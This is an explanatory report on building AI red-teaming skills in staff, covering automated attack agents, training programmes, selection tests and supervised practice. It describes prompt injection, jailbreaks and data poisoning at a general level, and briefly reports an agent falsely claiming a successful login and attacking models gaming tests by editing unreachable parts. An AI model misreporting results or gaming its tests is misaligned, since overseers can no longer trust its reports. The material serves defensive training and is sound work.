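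The contest results weaken the case for spending months learning to write injections by hand. But people designed the contest scenarios, so the comparison measured only skill at attacking a given situation. Wallace and colleagues say in a footnote that people may still find situations or kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't. People also had to decide which parts of a test GPT-Red was allowed to change, because an attacking model can otherwise succeed by editing something that a real attacker couldn't reach.

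### Agents as penetration testers

Lin and colleagues compared AI agents with the ten professionals on the university network, which had about 8,000 machines. The best agent was a version of ARTEMIS, a system in which one model supervises others. It came second out of 15 participants, and nine of the 11 findings it submitted were valid.

According to the paper's summary, some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. But the version that came second cost $59 an hour. The $18 version came seventh, and only 55 per cent of its submissions were valid. Neither version's cost includes the time of the researcher who watched every session, ready to stop the agent, or of the university employee who monitored the network.

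The agents and people made different mistakes. ARTEMIS once reported that it had logged in with a default password, when the server had only sent it back to the login page. It also missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found in a remote-control tool, partly because it struggled with graphical screens. But it broke into an old server that the professionals had abandoned when their browsers refused to open the page. The researchers chose four of the flaws ARTEMIS had missed, and it found all four when they gave it hints. It seemed to have more trouble recognising what was worth attacking than carrying out the attack. These agents used models from 2025, and newer models would probably do better.

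Later research found a similar weakness. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) reports that researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, reviewed 111 studies and found that agents could handle single stages of an attack but often lost track of passwords, accounts and routes when moving to the next. In one benchmark, agents completed the whole sequence 31 per cent of the time.

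Laboratory results can also be much better than results on live networks. According to the review, an agent called Incalmo reached its targets in 37 of 40 test environments, while the best alternative did so in three. But when Lin and colleagues ran Incalmo on the university network, it stalled while exploring and found nothing.

### Which tasks remain with people

An employer shouldn't base a long training programme on the current technical weaknesses of AI agents. Developers are working on agents that can use graphical interfaces and keep better records, so a person whose main advantage over agents is using those interfaces may soon lose it.

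People should be needed for longer to decide what to test, how to interpret findings and how much risk to accept, and Dheekonda and colleagues leave these decisions to them. Suppose an agent finds that the retailer's assistant refunds up to £5 without proof of purchase if a customer is polite. The retailer might call this a flaw, or prefer losing £5 to arguing with an honest customer. The agent can estimate how often these refunds happen, but somebody with authority over the refund budget has to decide whether they matter.

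People also need to limit what an agent does and check what it reports. The California researchers advise against letting one model both carry out an action and decide whether it worked. Before an agent tries a password it found in a log, they want a record of who owns the password and where the agent may try it. They also want the testing system to restore every file and permission the agent changes. A reliability engineer would already know much of this.

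Sprague (2026) adds in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* that if everyone hunts for flaws with the same models, they will all miss the same ones. Sprague runs HackerOne, which sells access to human testers, but the argument is reasonable.

Even if some tasks always need people, one person supervising agents might do the work of five testers. In the SANS survey, 49 per cent of organisations said AI had reduced the time they spent on manual analysis, but only 16 per cent said it had reduced headcount. These figures cover security work in general and are weak evidence about red teaming. An employer planning to retrain ten engineers should consider whether it will still need all ten in two years, and perhaps start by retraining two.

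Automation may also remove the simple tasks that beginners learn from. Coker reports an ISC2 survey in which 56 per cent of security professionals said AI had reduced the need for entry-level posts over the past year. Kam Karaji, a security director at the National Football League, told Coker that people learn how systems behave and how attackers think by doing routine work. A data scientist who has only read an agent's findings may not notice when one is false, because she has never tried to log in to a server and been sent back to the login page.

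In *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) argue that employers should use automation to improve testers' skills as well as to save time. They base this on content moderation, where social media companies automated part of the work to process more posts. Moderators had to keep up with little extra support, and many left or joined lawsuits. Zhang and colleagues suggest using software to prepare new testers by showing them gradually more disturbing material, and to produce variations on prompts written by experts. They also want testers to keep control of important judgements and to adapt tests to local circumstances that a standard tool would miss.

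They argue for how companies ought to use automation, but they don't show that companies will use it that way, or that testers with such tools find more flaws. The retailer could still apply their argument easily by asking each entrant to attack the assistant by hand for a day before she sees the agent's results. She would get some practice, and the retailer would learn whether she found anything the agent had missed.

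### A frontier laboratory, a bank and a small software firm

A laboratory that builds the most advanced models can afford experienced security specialists, so their scarcity is a weak reason to retrain staff. It should hire specialists to attack its networks and the servers that hold its models, where an amateur's mistake could do serious damage. Teaching its many machine learning engineers to write prompt injections by hand would be a poor use of their time if a model like GPT-Red can do it better. They would be more useful designing the scenarios used to train such a model and checking that its successful attacks are real. For this they need a short course on how attackers think and what they can realistically reach. The laboratory will also need experts in particular harms, such as biologists, to suggest tests that neither the specialists nor the engineers would think of.

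A bank usually already has a security team and people who check its statistical models. It should probably start by teaching a few of its penetration testers the topics on Givre's list, since they already know its systems and the limits on testing them. Someone from the model-checking team could then design the measurements, which would save the penetration testers months of studying statistics. The main difficulty may be finding time for the training, so managers should reduce the trainees' other duties before the course starts. Regulation may also restrict whom the bank can use. In the SANS survey, 26 per cent of organisations said that DORA, the European Union's law on digital resilience in finance, was affecting their hiring. Before moving a data scientist into the job, the bank should ask its regulator what qualifications testers need.

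Suppose a small software firm with 30 employees sells an AI booking assistant to hairdressers. It has too little red teaming work to keep a $220,000-a-year specialist busy, and losing an engineer for 20 weeks could delay its next product. It would do better to give one or two engineers a week or two of training, so they can test the assistant's answers and check which customers' records it can reach. It could then pay an outside firm to test the whole application before launch and after any major change.

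Until agents become more reliable, the firm could run one between outside tests, but it should not replace the outside testers, who could check the agent's findings on their next visit. The cheaper version of the ARTEMIS agent cost only $291 for 16 hours, but nearly half of its findings were wrong. An engineer with two weeks of training might spend days investigating false alarms or dismiss an important finding.

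## How staged curricula are built

A staged curriculum divides training into ordered stages, with a readiness test between them, so people can start at different points and still reach the same standard. It is meant to keep an engineer who has only two weeks for training from spending one of them on things she already knows.

Suppose the retailer wants a machine learning engineer to test its assistant. In a placement test, she can explain how a model reads an invoice, but not why changing a customer number in a web request might reveal somebody else's invoice. She skips the lessons on models and starts with web security. In each stage she studies a topic and practises on a system built for training, such as a copy of the assistant with invented customers. She then takes a test, and either moves on or gets more help with whatever she failed. In a final exercise she combines these skills, for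 example by getting the copy to issue a false refund and writing a report that a developer could act on.

A course catalogue lets learners choose which courses to take and in what order. A data scientist might take three courses on prompt injection because she has heard of it, and none on access control. A certificate records that someone passed an exam on a particular day. A learner who fails the exam may not know which earlier topic she hadn't learned well enough, and a pass tells her employer little about topics the exam didn't cover.

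### Programmes that start with security

Of the four programmes compared here, OffSec's comes closest to having all these parts. OffSec's *Introducing the AI Red Teaming Upskill Program* (2026), published in August, describes six stages for companies that want to train their own staff:

1. Foundations of cybersecurity and computing
2. Offensive security, including attacks on web applications and APIs
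3. Cloud systems, containers and modern infrastructure
4. Red team operations, such as moving between machines on a company network and avoiding detection
5. Red teaming of language models
6. Advanced AI red teaming

Employees take a placement assessment to get a recommended starting stage, and they can test out of earlier stages. Each stage combines lessons with practical labs. Employees can then take a four-hour test, and those who achieve at least 70 per cent of its objectives count as ready for more advanced work. The last stage ends with Synthetic Siege, a practice attack from AI-300, OffSec's advanced course. Employees can also take a certification exam, but they don't need it to complete the programme.

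The stage tests are optional too, so a manager who wants employees to pass one stage before starting the next has to require them. She should also check which objectives an employee missed. If one of a test's ten objectives is to stay within the permitted targets, someone could fail it, still score 90 per cent and go on to attack another company's system. Luck also affects scores. If the ten objectives were separate tasks, an employee who could do 60 per cent of such tasks would have a 38 per cent chance of completing at least seven, while one who could do 80 per cent would have a 12 per cent chance of completing fewer than seven.

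The announcement gives no hours for the six stages, but OffSec's *AI-300* lists 50 to 100 hours of content for that course alone, which costs at least $1,749. The course starts with how AI changes a red team's work and how to find AI systems on a network. Later modules cover agents, retrieval, the supply chain and the servers that models run on, and the eleventh and last module is a simulated attack on a whole company. Candidates have 24 hours to attack a practice network in a supervised exam, and another 24 to submit a report.

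SANS recommends taking four separate courses in order. Students start with SEC504, which covers hackers' tools and incident handling, to learn to think like attackers. SEC560 then teaches them how to run a penetration test across a company. The third course, SEC536, covers attacking AI systems. The last, SEC660, teaches students to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and develop their own techniques.

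The three-day SEC536 course is also available as 18 hours of self-paced study. The first part explains how models process text, then covers prompt injection and poisoned retrieval. The second part covers jailbreaks, exposed servers and APIs, and the third covers agents and the web pages around a model. The course has 15 full labs, or one every 72 minutes, which leaves little time for a student who gets stuck. But students keep the virtual machine, so they can repeat the labs afterwards or try them in a harder mode. The course prepares them for the GIAC AI Penetration Tester certificate exam.

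The ladder is advice, and SANS describes no placement test or check between courses. Each student has to judge where to start.

### Programmes that start with models

Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming 101* is a free series of ten videos. The first introduces the subject, and the second explains how generative models work and how developers train them. The next four cover direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection, single-message attacks, and attacks that gradually steer a model into misbehaving over a conversation. The seventh covers defences, and the last three show how to automate attacks with PyRIT. Viewers can watch the series in order or skip to the topics that interest them.

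Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Playground Labs* provides 12 practice challenges, first used in a course at the Black Hat conference in 2024. Six are easy, four medium and two hard. Several repeat an earlier challenge in a harder form. For example, learners plant instructions in a mock web page at all three levels, and they try one conversational attack with safety filters off before repeating it against guardrails. The labs aren't entirely free to use, because learners need access to a model through Microsoft's cloud service, as well as Python and Docker (a program for running containers).

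The standard version doesn't record progress and nobody marks the work, so learners decide for themselves whether they have succeeded. This is risky for beginners, who may believe a model that claims to have done something it hasn't. In the original course, reviewers read the conversations, scored them and gave feedback. The retailer could ask an experienced colleague to do the same.

Hack The Box, a company that sells hacking practice, built a much longer path with Google called *AI Red Teamer*. It announced the launch in January 2025 (Hack The Box, 2025) and the complete version a year later. The path has 12 modules divided into 230 sections. Learners first study machine learning theory, then build models such as a spam filter, and then survey the risks. The fourth module covers prompt injection. The next three cover attacks through a model's output, attacks on training data, and attacks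 on applications and systems. The last five cover evasion (three modules), privacy and defence.

A learner's review by 0xhackerfren, in *Hack The Box Academy*, puts the path's content at about 19 days, or around 150 hours at eight hours a day. 0xhackerfren took about two months alongside other commitments. Several modules end with a practical assessment, and since April 2026 the path has also had a final exam. Candidates have seven days to assess the AI systems of a simulated company (Hack The Box, *Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE*, 2026). To pass, they must also write a technical report of professional standard (Hack The Box, *Introducing the new HTB Certified Offensive AI Expert (HTB COAE)*).

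| Provider | Order | Length given | Practice | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSec | Four stages of security, then two of AI | 50 to 100 hours for AI-300 alone | Labs in every stage | Placement test; optional test after each stage; final lab |
| SANS | Two general hacking courses, then AI, then advanced exploits | 18 hours for the AI course | 15 full labs in the AI course | Certificate exam |
| Microsoft | How models work, attacks, defences, automation | Ten videos | 12 challenges | None |
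| Hack The Box | Theory and model building, then attacks, then defence | About 19 days | Exercises from the second module on | Assessments within modules; seven-day exam |

### What each order costs an entrant

OffSec starts with security because attackers can get in through the systems around a model, as with the bank's chatbot. This order suits penetration testers, who could probably test out of much of the first four stages and reach language models quickly. It also suits employers who need people for full-scope operations.

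A machine learning engineer gains much less from the placement test. OffSec lets people skip early stages, but the last two stages cover most of what she already knows. Suppose the first four stages take 60 hours each and she studies for five hours a week. She would reach language models after 48 weeks, including 12 weeks on red team operations, which she doesn't need for testing the retailer's assistant. The retailer would get no help from her during those 48 weeks, although she could have started checking the assistant's answers on her first day.

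Starting with models suits penetration testers who have never looked inside one. A machine learning engineer taking Microsoft's series can simply skip a video she doesn't need. But none of the ten episodes is about web access control or cloud permissions, so she could finish them all and still miss a flaw like the bank's SQL injection.

Different learners are likely to get stuck at different points in Hack The Box's path. According to 0xhackerfren, the fifth module assumes that learners already know SQL injection, command injection and cross-site scripting (planting code in a web page that runs when someone else opens it). A machine learning engineer who found the first four modules easy might have to stop and study these attacks for weeks.

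Security people seem to get stuck one module later, when the mathematics starts. 0xhackerfren ran into it "like it was a brick wall". In *AI Red Teamer by HackTheBox review*, ch3ngo gave the three evasion modules four, three and two stars out of five, and the privacy module one. ch3ngo thought the evasion material was well made and attributed its low scores to having a background in security. Belt writes in *Retex* that, as a penetration tester, they could already map a target, combine small flaws into a serious attack and write a report. But the calculus behind evasion attacks was new to them, and the modules alone didn't always explain it well enough.

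These three accounts are by volunteers who liked the subject enough to write about it, and none describes a career in machine learning. They show what security people find hard, but nobody from machine learning has written an equivalent account of the fifth module.

An employer can avoid much of this by letting the order vary. The retailer's engineer has to understand HTTP before she tries to fetch another customer's invoice, but she can check the assistant's advice on returns without that knowledge. If each lesson comes just before the task that needs it, she can do useful work between lessons.

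### Research on tests and guidance

The idea of a test between stages comes from mastery learning, which dates from the 1960s. Students take as long as they need to reach a set level of skill, instead of all moving on at the same time with different levels. Evidence for Learning's *Mastery learning* explains that students typically need 80 per cent on a unit's test before they go on. Those who fall short get extra help, such as tutoring, and then try again.

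Evidence for Learning estimates that mastery learning gives school students five months of extra progress, but calls the evidence limited. It would be unwise to expect the same gain from adults who study around their jobs. OffSec's stage tests resemble mastery learning, but its announcement doesn't describe the other half of the method, which is extra teaching for people who fail. *Show me the mastery learning* (2025) found competing versions of the method in computing courses.

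A medical study is closer to red teaming in that it tested a practical skill. In *Mastery learning improves students skills in inserting intravenous access*, 97.2 per cent of medical students passed a test straight after training, but only 74.5 per cent passed eight days later. The average score fell only from 20.50 to 20.06 points, so many students must have been just above the pass mark the first time. An employer who tests people at the end of a course may therefore overestimate their skill. Repeating the test a week or two later takes little effort and would show who needs more practice.

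Beginners can keep only a few new ideas in mind at once, so they benefit from worked examples and step-by-step instructions. People who already know the material may learn less from the same guidance because they have to read through explanations they don't need. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect.

Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* reports a 2025 meta-analysis of the expertise reversal effect by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, which combined 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with more support, by 0.505 standard deviations, and learners with a lot of prior knowledge did better with less, by 0.428. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a beginner with more support would outscore a beginner with less in about 64 per cent of randomly chosen pairs. Among learners who already know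 the material, the one with less support would score higher in about 62 per cent of pairs.

The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, which is mildly encouraging for training engineers. But the studies measured learning in education, and someone who does well in lessons may still fail to find flaws in an unfamiliar system.

The retailer should also judge expertise task by task rather than sort staff into experts and beginners. Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* points out that "expertise" in this research means narrow knowledge of a particular task. A machine learning engineer with ten years' experience is an expert at comparing two models but a beginner at web attacks. She needs a step-by-step guide the first time she intercepts a request, but for a measured test, the retailer could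 give her the goal and let her design the test herself.

#### A course that adjusts to the learner

*Smart Environment for Adaptive Learning of Cybersecurity Skills* (Vykopal, Seda and colleagues, 2023) describes software that makes this adjustment automatically. Learners answer eight questions, then work through several phases. Each phase has versions of the same task at different levels of difficulty, and the software picks one for each person. In a trial, 114 people used the software in two security exercises.

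To do this, it checks whether the learner answered the relevant questions correctly, typed the expected commands, submitted the right answers, finished in time and managed without looking at the solution. An instructor decides how much each check counts. The software turns the results into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose there are three versions, with 1 the hardest, and the five checks count equally. A learner who got the questions wrong and ran out of time, but passed the other three checks, would score 0.6. The software multiplies the number of versions by the shortfall, drops the fraction and adds one:

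3 × (1 − 0.6) = 1.2, which becomes 1, and 1 + 1 = 2

She gets the middle version. If she had looked at the solution, the software would have ignored her commands, answers and time, since she might have copied them. Her score could then have been at most 0.2, and she would have gotten the easiest version.

All 65 people who took the first exercise finished it. In an earlier study of ordinary exercises with a fixed set of tasks, *Reinforcing Cybersecurity Hands-on Training With Adaptive Learning* (2022), only 45 of 95 students finished without looking at a solution. The two figures aren't comparable because the easiest version of each task in the new exercise included the solution. Vykopal and colleagues also had no group that took the same exercise without the adjustments. Their results show that nearly anyone can finish a course like this, but not that people learn more from it.

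On the second, harder exercise, 18 of 21 people finished with an instructor present, compared with 15 of 28 who worked alone. Instructors gave technical help but no hints. Some of the gap must be due to the participants, since the supervised group were finalists in a national security competition. But the reasons for dropping out were ordinary. One person couldn't open a file, one was stuck even with the solution, and two had been interrupted. A retailer that buys self-paced training should probably reserve time for it in the working week and name someone who can fix a broken lab.

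### Three routes through the levels of work

The hours below are estimates for study and exercises, and exclude supervised tests of a real system. They start from the lengths that 0xhackerfren and ch3ngo list for Hack The Box's modules, such as eight hours for prompt injection and three days for attacks on training data. The largest addition to those lengths is for web security basics, where people's needs vary most. Any figure could easily be half or double what a particular person needs.

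| Estimated hours | Machine learning engineer | Data scientist | Site reliability engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour testing | 15 | 20 | 30 |
| Measured and automated testing | 40 | 40 | 160 |
| Application testing | 250 | 300 | 150 |
| Pipeline and infrastructure testing | 100 | 160 | 80 |
| All four | 405 | 520 | 420 |

#### The machine learning engineer

She can skip Microsoft's second episode and the first two Hack The Box modules, which saves about 16 hours. She starts with behaviour testing, where what's new to her is starting from a harm instead of a technique. A good exercise would be to find three ways the assistant could cost a customer money without any jailbreak. She also has to practise keeping records that make her tests repeatable.

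The next stage is measured testing, because the trainee already knows how to program and compare models. She still has to learn to choose an outcome worth counting and to check an automated judge's verdicts against her own labels.

Application testing will take most of her time. She should begin with HTTP, access control and common web attacks, using deliberately flawed practice sites. She would then be able to follow Hack The Box's modules on prompt injection, output attacks, and applications and systems, which together take about 24 hours. She can leave the three evasion modules, about 48 hours, until the retailer wants its forgery detector tested. For pipeline testing, she already understands retraining but has to learn about cloud permissions, containers and how to undo a change.

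The earlier guess of 20 weeks of full-time training to teach her to test a whole application comes to 800 hours. In the table, studying behaviour and application testing accounts for 265 of these. She would spend the other 535, or about 13 weeks, doing tests under supervision.

#### The data scientist

The data scientist can skip sampling and margins of error. She may need a few hours on how a language model reads its input, especially if she has only worked with tables of numbers. In measured testing, she has to get used to an opponent who will pick the one wording that works. Belt recommends rebuilding at least one attack without copying the lab. This would suit her well because it would quickly show whether she understood the method or had only run somebody else's code.

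After about 60 hours she could help with behaviour testing and measured testing, and many data scientists might sensibly stop there. Application testing takes her the longest to learn. She could start by opening her browser's developer tools and watching what the retailer's site sends when she uploads an invoice. She also needs to learn about networks, cloud permissions and containers for pipeline testing. A data engineer would probably learn that part in about half the time.

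#### The site reliability engineer

The reliability engineer should study the material in a different order. She can skip HTTP, containers, cloud permissions and most of the material on undoing changes. She still has to begin with behaviour testing, since she has had little practice judging a model's answers.

The second stage is pipeline testing. Hack The Box's module on building models takes about eight hours and would teach the trainee how training data affects a model's results. She could then practise poisoning a small model and loading an unsafe model file on a disposable machine. Until she has studied measured testing, a colleague should compare the retrained models with the originals.

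A site reliability engineer already knows how the parts of an application connect, so for application testing she mostly needs to learn how people attack them. Measured testing comes last because she may have to learn experimental design almost from scratch. She may not need that stage if the team already has a data scientist.

None of these routes prepares anyone to lead a full-scope operation, although OffSec's fourth stage and SANS's courses on penetration testing and exploits teach some of the necessary skills.

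### Job outcomes and out-of-date lessons

In their programme descriptions, none of the four providers reports how many participants went on to work as AI red teamers or compares staged training with the same material taught without stages. Such a comparison would need to give two groups of similar entrants the same number of training hours, then test both on a system neither had seen.

Completion counts are a poor substitute because a path can grow after people complete it. According to a Hack The Box profile page, 430 users have the badge for completing its path. The user profiled there earned it on 30 January 2025, three days after the launch, when the path was much shorter. An employer who sees the badge on a CV should therefore ask when the applicant earned it.

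The content changes quickly. When ch3ngo began the path, it cost roughly 500 of the credits that Hack The Box sells. New modules appeared before ch3ngo finished, and the price rose to 970. Much of one module now covers the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools that dates only from 2024.

Practice targets also become outdated. Microsoft's challenges date from 2024, and its setup instructions give GPT-4o as an example model. ch3ngo warns that the practice models are simpler than commercial ones, which developers often train to resist known attacks. An entrant who has only beaten old models may be overconfident about current ones. Certificates change more slowly than the attacks. OffSec's OSAI+ designation lapses after three years unless the holder maintains it, while the plain OSAI certificate never expires.

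Other lessons last much longer. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity education in the AI era*, reports that many of the weaknesses AI exploits are old ones, so the basics of security are still worth teaching. What entrants learn about HTTP, access control and sample sizes will probably still apply in five years, whereas a list of jailbreaks may be useless in one. The retailer could buy courses for the lasting material and write the rest itself. Whenever its testers find a serious flaw, they could keep a copy of the unfixed assistant, with invented customers, as an exercise for the next entrant.

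## Choosing entrants and judging when they are ready

The retailer has to choose whom to train before it spends several hundred hours on each person. Suppose 30 staff volunteer for three places. A manager might pick the people with the most years in technical jobs, the ones with certificates, or the ones who talk well about hacking in casual conversation. Psychologists have measured how well such methods predict performance, though in other jobs.

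### What predicts performance at work

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, compare recent estimates with the figures from a much-cited 1998 summary. Each figure is a correlation between a selection method and job performance:

| Method | 1998 estimate | Newer estimate | Chance that the better-rated of two people performs better |
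|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

The last column uses the newer estimates and assumes that ratings and performance both follow a bell curve. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and interviewers score the answers against a written standard. A work sample is a test whose conditions are "highly similar to essential challenges and situations on an actual job", according to a definition quoted in *Predicting Performance in Higher Education Using Proximal Predictors*.

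The estimates fell mainly because of a dispute about a statistical correction. Employers tend to hire people who score well, so scores vary less among staff than among applicants, which makes a test look less useful than it is. Researchers correct for this, but Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier researchers took large corrections from studies of applicants and wrongly applied them to studies of existing staff, which make up about 80 per cent of the total. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the new ranking "flawed and misleading" because some methods may rank lower only because their figures weren't corrected. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) reply in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation* that most of the complaints concern other choices they made. The retailer doesn't have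 to settle this, because work samples and structured interviews rank far above years of experience in both sets of estimates.

The finding that experience predicts performance poorly matters most to entrants. *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) combined results from 81 groups of workers. Experience gained before joining an employer had a correlation of 0.06 with job performance and no correlation with whether people left. Even experience in a relevant job or task had a correlation of only 0.07 with performance. Prior experience predicted performance somewhat better when people had just started, though few studies looked at this. The studies followed people who had got the job, most of whom presumably knew the basics. The retailer therefore has reason to ignore the difference between three and eight years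 in security, but not to let someone who has never seen a web request test a whole application alone.

Sackett and colleagues give no figure for certificates. ISC2 (2026), which sells security certifications, surveyed 1,533 certificate holders in six countries, and many said their knowledge and job performance had improved. The survey relied on self-assessment and covered only people who had chosen to get a certificate, so it can't show whether they work better than colleagues without one.

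Sackett and colleagues also warn that work samples and knowledge tests generally don't suit jobs whose skills people learn after joining. The retailer would make this mistake if it asked a data scientist to find an SQL injection flaw before teaching her what one was. Its work sample should cover only what an entrant needs from the first day, such as recognising harm, checking what really happened, keeping a usable record and respecting limits. The figure of 0.33 may not hold for a test like that.

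### A two-hour work sample

Each candidate gets a copy of the support assistant with invented customers, two test accounts, the returns policy and a page showing every payment the system makes. A one-page brief explains in plain English that the assistant reads the customer's messages and any uploaded document together. It asks candidates to find ways the assistant could cause somebody a loss, and to stop and tell the supervisor if they see details of anyone other than the two test customers.

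The retailer plants five faults in the copy:

- The assistant says customers can return opened mattresses, although the policy forbids it.
- It refunds the same order twice if the customer starts a second chat.
- It obeys a note typed at the foot of an invoice about half the time.
- It sometimes announces a refund that the payment page doesn't show.
- It reveals another invented customer's address if someone mistypes an order number.

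The candidate has 10 minutes to read and ask questions, 60 to explore, 20 to repeat her most important finding and 30 to write it up for a developer who wasn't there. Scorers then use fixed points:

| Points | What earns full marks |
|---|---|
| 6 | A scorer can repeat the main finding from the report without asking for help |
| 5 | The report explains who would lose what, and puts the worst problem first |
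| 5 | The candidate checked the payment page and gave the number of attempts and successes |
| 4 | She tried several different ideas and changed course when a result surprised her |

Candidates get no points for naming an attack. A candidate who writes only "indirect prompt injection, critical severity" scores zero out of six for repeatability. One who writes "I typed a line under the total saying the claim was settled, and the assistant closed it in 5 of 10 tries" gets all six points, even if she has never heard the term. The number of planted faults a candidate finds doesn't count either, because it depends too much on luck. If a note on an invoice works half the time, half of the candidates who try it once will see it fail. For the same reason, scorers should make at least five attempts before deciding that a finding can't be repeated. With that note, all five attempts would fail only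 about 3 per cent of the time.

Candidates must also stay within the test's limits. A candidate who attacks the live website, or keeps collecting addresses after seeing the first, fails regardless of her total score. If she breaks the limits in a test with a supervisor in the room, the retailer shouldn't give her access to real customers' records.

Two people should score each report separately, without seeing the candidate's CV. The retailer can then hold a structured interview, and might ask every candidate about a time when a result looked right but was wrong, and how they found out. Machine learning, data and reliability engineers could all answer that from their own work. Interviewers should also ask candidates to explain their reports and predict what would happen if one detail changed. Candidates may use an AI assistant to write, as testers do at work, but they have to understand what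 they hand in.

The retailer should decide in advance to put both scores on the same scale, count each as half and take the three highest totals. Managers will be tempted to go with their overall impression instead. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues combined studies of this practice and found that predictions were substantially worse when people weighed the information by judgement instead of using a formula, even if they knew the job well.

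Work samples raise a fairness problem. In the research that Sackett and colleagues compiled, White people scored higher than Black people by an average of 0.67 standard deviations on work samples, compared with 0.23 on structured interviews. This gap is a good reason to use both methods and to remove any difficulty the job doesn't require, such as an unfamiliar keyboard or idioms in the brief. NICE, the American programme behind the NICE Framework, also advises employers to tell candidates what to expect and to allow adjustments for those who ask.

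Even a good test will often pick the wrong person. If two volunteers take a work sample test of average predictive accuracy, the lower scorer will be the better performer about 39 per cent of the time. The retailer will learn much more from watching people work than from their test scores.

### What readiness means at each level

A newcomer is ready for a level of work when she can do it unsupervised on a system she hasn't practised on. Someone else has to confirm the result, because a person who misreads her own findings will also misjudge her readiness.

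| Level | Evidence of readiness |
|---|---|
| Behaviour testing | Colleagues can repeat her findings and agree they are harmful; she passes on answers she can't judge, such as advice on mixing chemicals |
| Application testing | She finds most of the faults planted in an unfamiliar application, including ordinary web flaws, and traces whether each action really happened |
| Measured and automated testing | She defines success before starting, checks the automated judge against her own labels, and reports a range that a statistician accepts |
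| Pipeline and infrastructure testing | She shows that a change reached the model in a copy of the pipeline, then undoes it, and an engineer confirms that nothing remains |
| Full-scope operations | Experienced specialists have watched her lead parts of several operations and stop when she should |

One good report isn't enough to show that a tester is ready. A tester who writes a repeatable report only half the time has a 12.5 per cent chance of writing three in a row, but only a 3 per cent chance of writing five. Five in a row is a reasonable standard for behaviour testing, where each report may take an hour. Pipeline tests can take weeks, so the retailer may have to accept two and supervise the tester more closely afterwards.

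A certification attests only to the minimum skills its provider requires, usually as a pass or a fail, and employers don't generally treat it as a licence to practise, according to a discussion paper for the NICE community by Morris, Spires and colleagues (2024). Many exams consist of multiple-choice questions, which test knowledge cheaply. Practical exams like OffSec's are much closer to the job. But an outside examiner can't know whether a candidate understands how the retailer's refunds work, or whether its developers can use what she writes.

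#### Hannah and Omar

Suppose Hannah has passed a demanding practical exam in attacking AI systems. In her first month at the retailer, she reports that she got a refund by hiding text in an invoice. A colleague follows her report 20 times and never gets a refund. Hannah didn't save the invoice, and she can't remember what she had typed earlier in the same chat.

Her finding may still be real. An attack that works 5 per cent of the time has a 36 per cent chance of failing 20 times in a row (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). The assistant may also have changed since, or it may have announced a refund that it never made. Someone should check the payment records for the refund before dismissing her report. But nobody can fix a fault they can't find, or tell whether a fix has worked. Hannah isn't ready to test alone at any level, although her exam suggests that she knows plenty of attacks. Her problem is probably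 easy to solve. If software records every message and file automatically, and a colleague repeats each finding before she submits it, she may produce five good reports within weeks.

Omar works in the returns department and has no certificate. He has found four flaws that the developers confirmed and fixed. All four involved false advice or double refunds, and a colleague reproduced each one from Omar's notes.

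Omar may be ready for behaviour testing, but the retailer should first ask how many reports he filed. Four confirmed flaws in five reports would suggest good judgement, while four in sixty would mean that colleagues spent most of their checking time on mistaken reports. The confirmed flaws also don't show what he missed, so the retailer could give him an unfamiliar application with ten planted faults. If he finds all the refund errors but never tries changing a customer number, he isn't ready to test a whole application alone. He could still test its answers alone while he learns web security.

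An employer that relied on certificates would have let Hannah work alone and turned Omar away. Taking an exam later might still be worthwhile for Omar if outside customers ask for one.

### The first months of supervised work

Before a newcomer tests a real system, she needs written authorisation from someone entitled to give it. In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime, even if the motive is good. The authorisation should list the systems, accounts, methods and dates it covers, name a person who can halt the test, and explain what to do with customers' data. The retailer should have a lawyer check it, particularly if testers or servers are abroad.

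If another company doesn't answer a request to test its system, the red teamer doesn't have permission. Feffer and colleagues asked several companies to let them attack closed models for their study of red-teaming instructions. The companies didn't answer, so the researchers left those models out and accepted a narrower study. A newcomer who wants to test the retailer's payment provider should likewise ask first, and leave the provider out if it doesn't answer.

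She also needs to know what to do if an attack produces dangerous material. Feffer and colleagues' attacks produced a story containing usable detail on making ricin, a poison. They published enough of the story to show this, but cut it before the working steps. They kept the full set of attacks and replies off the public web, though researchers and the affected developers can request it. If the retailer's assistant explains how to make a poisonous gas, the newcomer should stop, save the exchange where only a few named people can open it, and tell her supervisor. She shouldn't paste it into the team's chat, ask the assistant for more detail or test whether the recipe works. Some material, such as sexual images of children, is illegal even to possess, so the authorisation should forbid any attempt to produce it.

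For the first few weeks, a new red teamer could test alongside an experienced colleague, with one typing and the other keeping the record, and swap roles every hour. She would see which odd replies he follows up and which he ignores. Later they can test the same feature separately and compare lists. If he found an exposed customer record and she didn't, they can check her log to see whether she never tried the request or tried it and misread the reply, since she would need a different lesson in each case.

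A colleague should reproduce every finding before it reaches the developers, and the newcomer should then follow it until the fix has been tested. Majumdar and colleagues recommend that organisations track each problem, rank it by risk, fix it and verify that the fix hasn't caused a new one. If she retests the double refund herself, she may discover that the assistant now refuses a second refund even when a customer returned two kettles. She will also learn which of her reports the developers understood.

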